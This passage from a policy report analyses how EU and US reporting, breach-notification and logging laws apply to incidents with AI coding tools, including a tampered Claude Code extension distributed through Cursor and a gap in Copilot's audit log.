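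National market surveillance authorities will enforce the Act, with fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. They probably can't yet fine a company for reporting late, though law firms and Bakas describe the fines as a present risk for companies that don't report. The Act's preamble lists only two parts that apply before December 2027, the reporting duties and the rules on the bodies that assess products, and the provisions on fines are in neither.

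### Cursor's dates against the deadlines

The altered Claude Code extension appeared in Cursor's marketplace seven weeks after the duties began. The times below are in UTC, converted from the Pacific times in CNA's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension*. They rest on the assumptions that the incident was reportable and that Cursor became aware of it by the time the extension was removed.

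| Time (UTC, 2026) | What happened | Reporting deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 29 October, 09:27 | The altered extension went live | |
| 29 October, 20:35 | Cursor had removed it | Latest start of the clock |
| 30 October | Cursor notified customers | Early warning due by 20:35 |
| 1 November | Cursor blocked the last malicious activity | Notification due by 20:35 |
| 13 November | Cursor published the cause | None for a public explanation |
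| 1 December | | Final report due, if Cursor notified on 1 November |

Cursor's public notice the next day, with instructions for finding the attacker's key, looks like adequate warning to people who had installed the extension. Its report of 13 November came well before a final report to the authorities would have been due. Whether Cursor filed anything with them isn't public.

The duty to report depends first on which product the incident affected. The extension was Anthropic's, and Cursor only distributed it. Cursor probably still had to report, because its own editor loaded the malicious code, and the Cyber Resilience Act's definition of a severe incident includes malicious code on users' systems. Cursor could argue that intruders attacked its marketplace and left its editor unharmed. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the Commission's guidance doesn't treat systems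 for distributing updates as part of the product. Anthropic might have had to report too, because the code was in a copy of its product, although Anthropic's systems were not compromised.

It is also unclear when Cursor became aware of the incident. The theft of the credential for publishing extensions may have been reportable even before the intruders used it, because an incident is severe if it *could* lead to malicious code on users' systems. If Cursor knew before 29 October that the intruders had the credential, the 24 hours began when it found out. Its internal alerts and access logs would show when that was, but Cursor hasn't published them.

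The theft of the session traces probably falls outside this Act, because Cursor shared them with Fireworks largely to train models, and its editor would have worked if they had not been stored. Data protection law matters more for the people whose data is in the traces.

Article 14 sets no minimum number of victims, and it doesn't require any of the 5,000 users to have been in the EU, as long as Cursor offers the product there.

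### Breaches of personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies alongside the Cyber Resilience Act, so one incident can require reports under both. A personal data breach is a security failure that leads to the loss, alteration or disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it. The *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, must notify a data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The controller must also tell the people affected without undue delay if the risk to them is high. In November 2025 the Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports to the authority only for high-risk breaches.

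A *processor*, which handles data for a controller, has to tell the controller about a breach without undue delay. European regulators consider the controller aware of the breach once the processor has told it, so the controller's 72-hour reporting period can start long after the breach.

When employees use Notion's assistant at work, the employer is normally the controller, Notion is its processor, and Fireworks is a processor for Notion. If intruders copied the conversations on 24 October, an employer that heard from Notion on 9 November had until 12 November to notify its authority, 19 days after the theft. In a chain like this, the people affected could hear late even if every company met its own deadline.

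Cursor decided to use customers' traces for training, which probably made it the controller for that use. If so, it would have had to judge how much risk the stolen traces posed to the people whose data they contained. A working password in a trace is a strong reason to rate that risk as high.

The controller doesn't have to notify the people affected if encryption or a similar measure makes the data unreadable to the thief. Encrypting prompts and file contents separately therefore gives vendors a legal advantage as well as a practical one.

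Under the GDPR, a notice to affected people must describe the breach, its likely consequences, the measures taken, and where to get more information. It need not list what the intruder did in a particular account. Anthropic's emails about infostealers contained most of the required elements, whether or not the GDPR required the emails.

### Duties to keep logs

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically for as long as they are in use. The logs must make it possible to spot risks and monitor how the system runs. The provider and the organisation that uses the system must each keep the logs they control for at least six months.

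An AI system is high-risk if it is a safety part of a regulated product such as a lift, is itself one of certain regulated products, or serves a listed purpose such as hiring, grading students, judging creditworthiness or policing. The duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026 and August 2027. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

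Writing software isn't on the list of high-risk uses. If a developer uses Claude Code to build a program that ranks job applicants, the program is high-risk, but Claude Code isn't. A tool can become high-risk when someone gives it a new purpose. An employer that had an agent read developers' session traces and recommend whom to promote would be using AI to evaluate workers, which is on the list.

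The AI Act separately requires companies that make the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. Most of the coding-tool incidents described so far would be much less serious than these.

The Cyber Resilience Act's logging rule will matter more for coding tools. From 11 December 2027, Annex I requires products to record and monitor relevant internal activity, including access to data and changes to it, and to let the user opt out. The manufacturer's risk assessment determines how the rule applies to its product. The rule doesn't specify which fields to log or how long to keep them. Anthropic could argue that Claude Code's session traces already comply, since they record commands and users can turn them off. The rule may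 therefore change little for products that already keep a detailed trace, and it doesn't give employers or outside investigators a right to see the log.

### Consumers and investors in the United States

The US has no general federal law like Article 14 for software makers. Instead, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has broad power over unfair or deceptive practices. A statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead them.

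This standard could apply to incorrect notices and documentation, such as Amazon's first bulletin on the Q incident and Microsoft's description of Copilot's audit log as complete. The FTC would still have to show that the error mattered to customers' decisions, and there is no sign that it has pursued either case. A case against a vendor that stays silent is harder to bring, because an omission is normally deceptive only if it makes something else the company said or did misleading. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a vendor to publish less.

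The FTC is now using this power to examine AI companies. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported in mid-October that the agency had confirmed subpoenas to both companies over possible consumer protection violations. The subpoenas reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reported that the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later that month. A subpoena isn't a finding that a company broke the law. It can give the FTC internal records that customers and researchers cannot demand, although the agency need not publish them.

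All US states require notice when certain kinds of personal data are stolen, which is why the scale of Uber's losses emerged one state filing at a time. Most of these laws list the kinds of data they cover. California's list includes an email address combined with a password or security answer that opens an online account, but it doesn't mention session keys, so a vendor could argue that the theft of a session key alone doesn't require notice.

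A rule that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2023 also requires listed companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident to investors within four business days of deciding that it is *material*, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. They must make that decision without unreasonable delay. The US Attorney General can postpone disclosure to protect national security or public safety. Companies must describe the nature, scope, timing and likely effect of the incident, but they can leave out technical details that would hinder their response.

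Few incidents with a coding tool would be material for companies as large as Amazon or Microsoft. Ten developers could lose all their work without any effect an investor would notice. Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026 and would also come under the rule once listed. Coding tools are a much bigger part of its business, so a serious flaw in Claude Code could be material for Anthropic when a similar flaw in Amazon Q would not be for Amazon.

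### What remains up to the vendor

No law described here requires a vendor to give a subscriber an itemised record of usage. The closest is the right to a copy of one's own personal data, under the GDPR and UK law. De Swardt could have asked Anthropic for the records tied to his account, but Anthropic would normally have had a month to answer, which is a long wait for someone whose allowance is running out. Such a request can cover log entries. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice decided that a customer of a Finnish bank was entitled to know when and why its staff had looked up his data. But the right applies only to data that the company has kept, and the company may withhold details that would infringe other people's rights. It doesn't require a vendor to record each request separately or show usage by login.

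None of these laws clearly required Microsoft to tell customers that it had repaired Copilot's audit log. Copilot had shown users only files they were allowed to open, so the missing entries were not obviously a breach of personal data. If the gap had surfaced after September 2026 and an employee had deliberately used it to hide what they read, it might have counted as an actively exploited vulnerability. But that would have required reliable evidence, and the log that should have contained it was incomplete.

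From December 2027, Annex I to the Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to publish information about vulnerabilities once they have released a fix, whether or not anyone has exploited them. The information must include the affected products, the severity, and help for users. Anthropic, for example, would have to publish an advisory when it fixed a vulnerability in Claude Code's sandbox. It is less certain that the requirement would cover a flaw in Copilot's log, because standalone cloud services are generally outside the Act. That would depend on whether Copilot counts as part of an installed product such as Word.

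Vendors will also decide how much of the evidence for their reassurances to publish. They must describe an incident's impact to the authorities, but they need not publish how many people installed a tampered version, which records they searched, or why they believe the malicious code failed.

A vendor can still reject a researcher's claim that a behaviour is a flaw. From December 2027, manufacturers must have a policy for handling vulnerability reports and offer users a contact point that isn't only automated, but neither duty obliges them to agree with a report. A researcher who disagrees with the vendor can already report the behaviour to a national CSIRT, but must contact it directly because ENISA's platform doesn't yet accept voluntary reports. If someone has already used the flaw in an attack, the CSIRT must inform the manufacturer without undue delay, and a credible report of such an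 attack can start the manufacturer's 24-hour reporting deadline.
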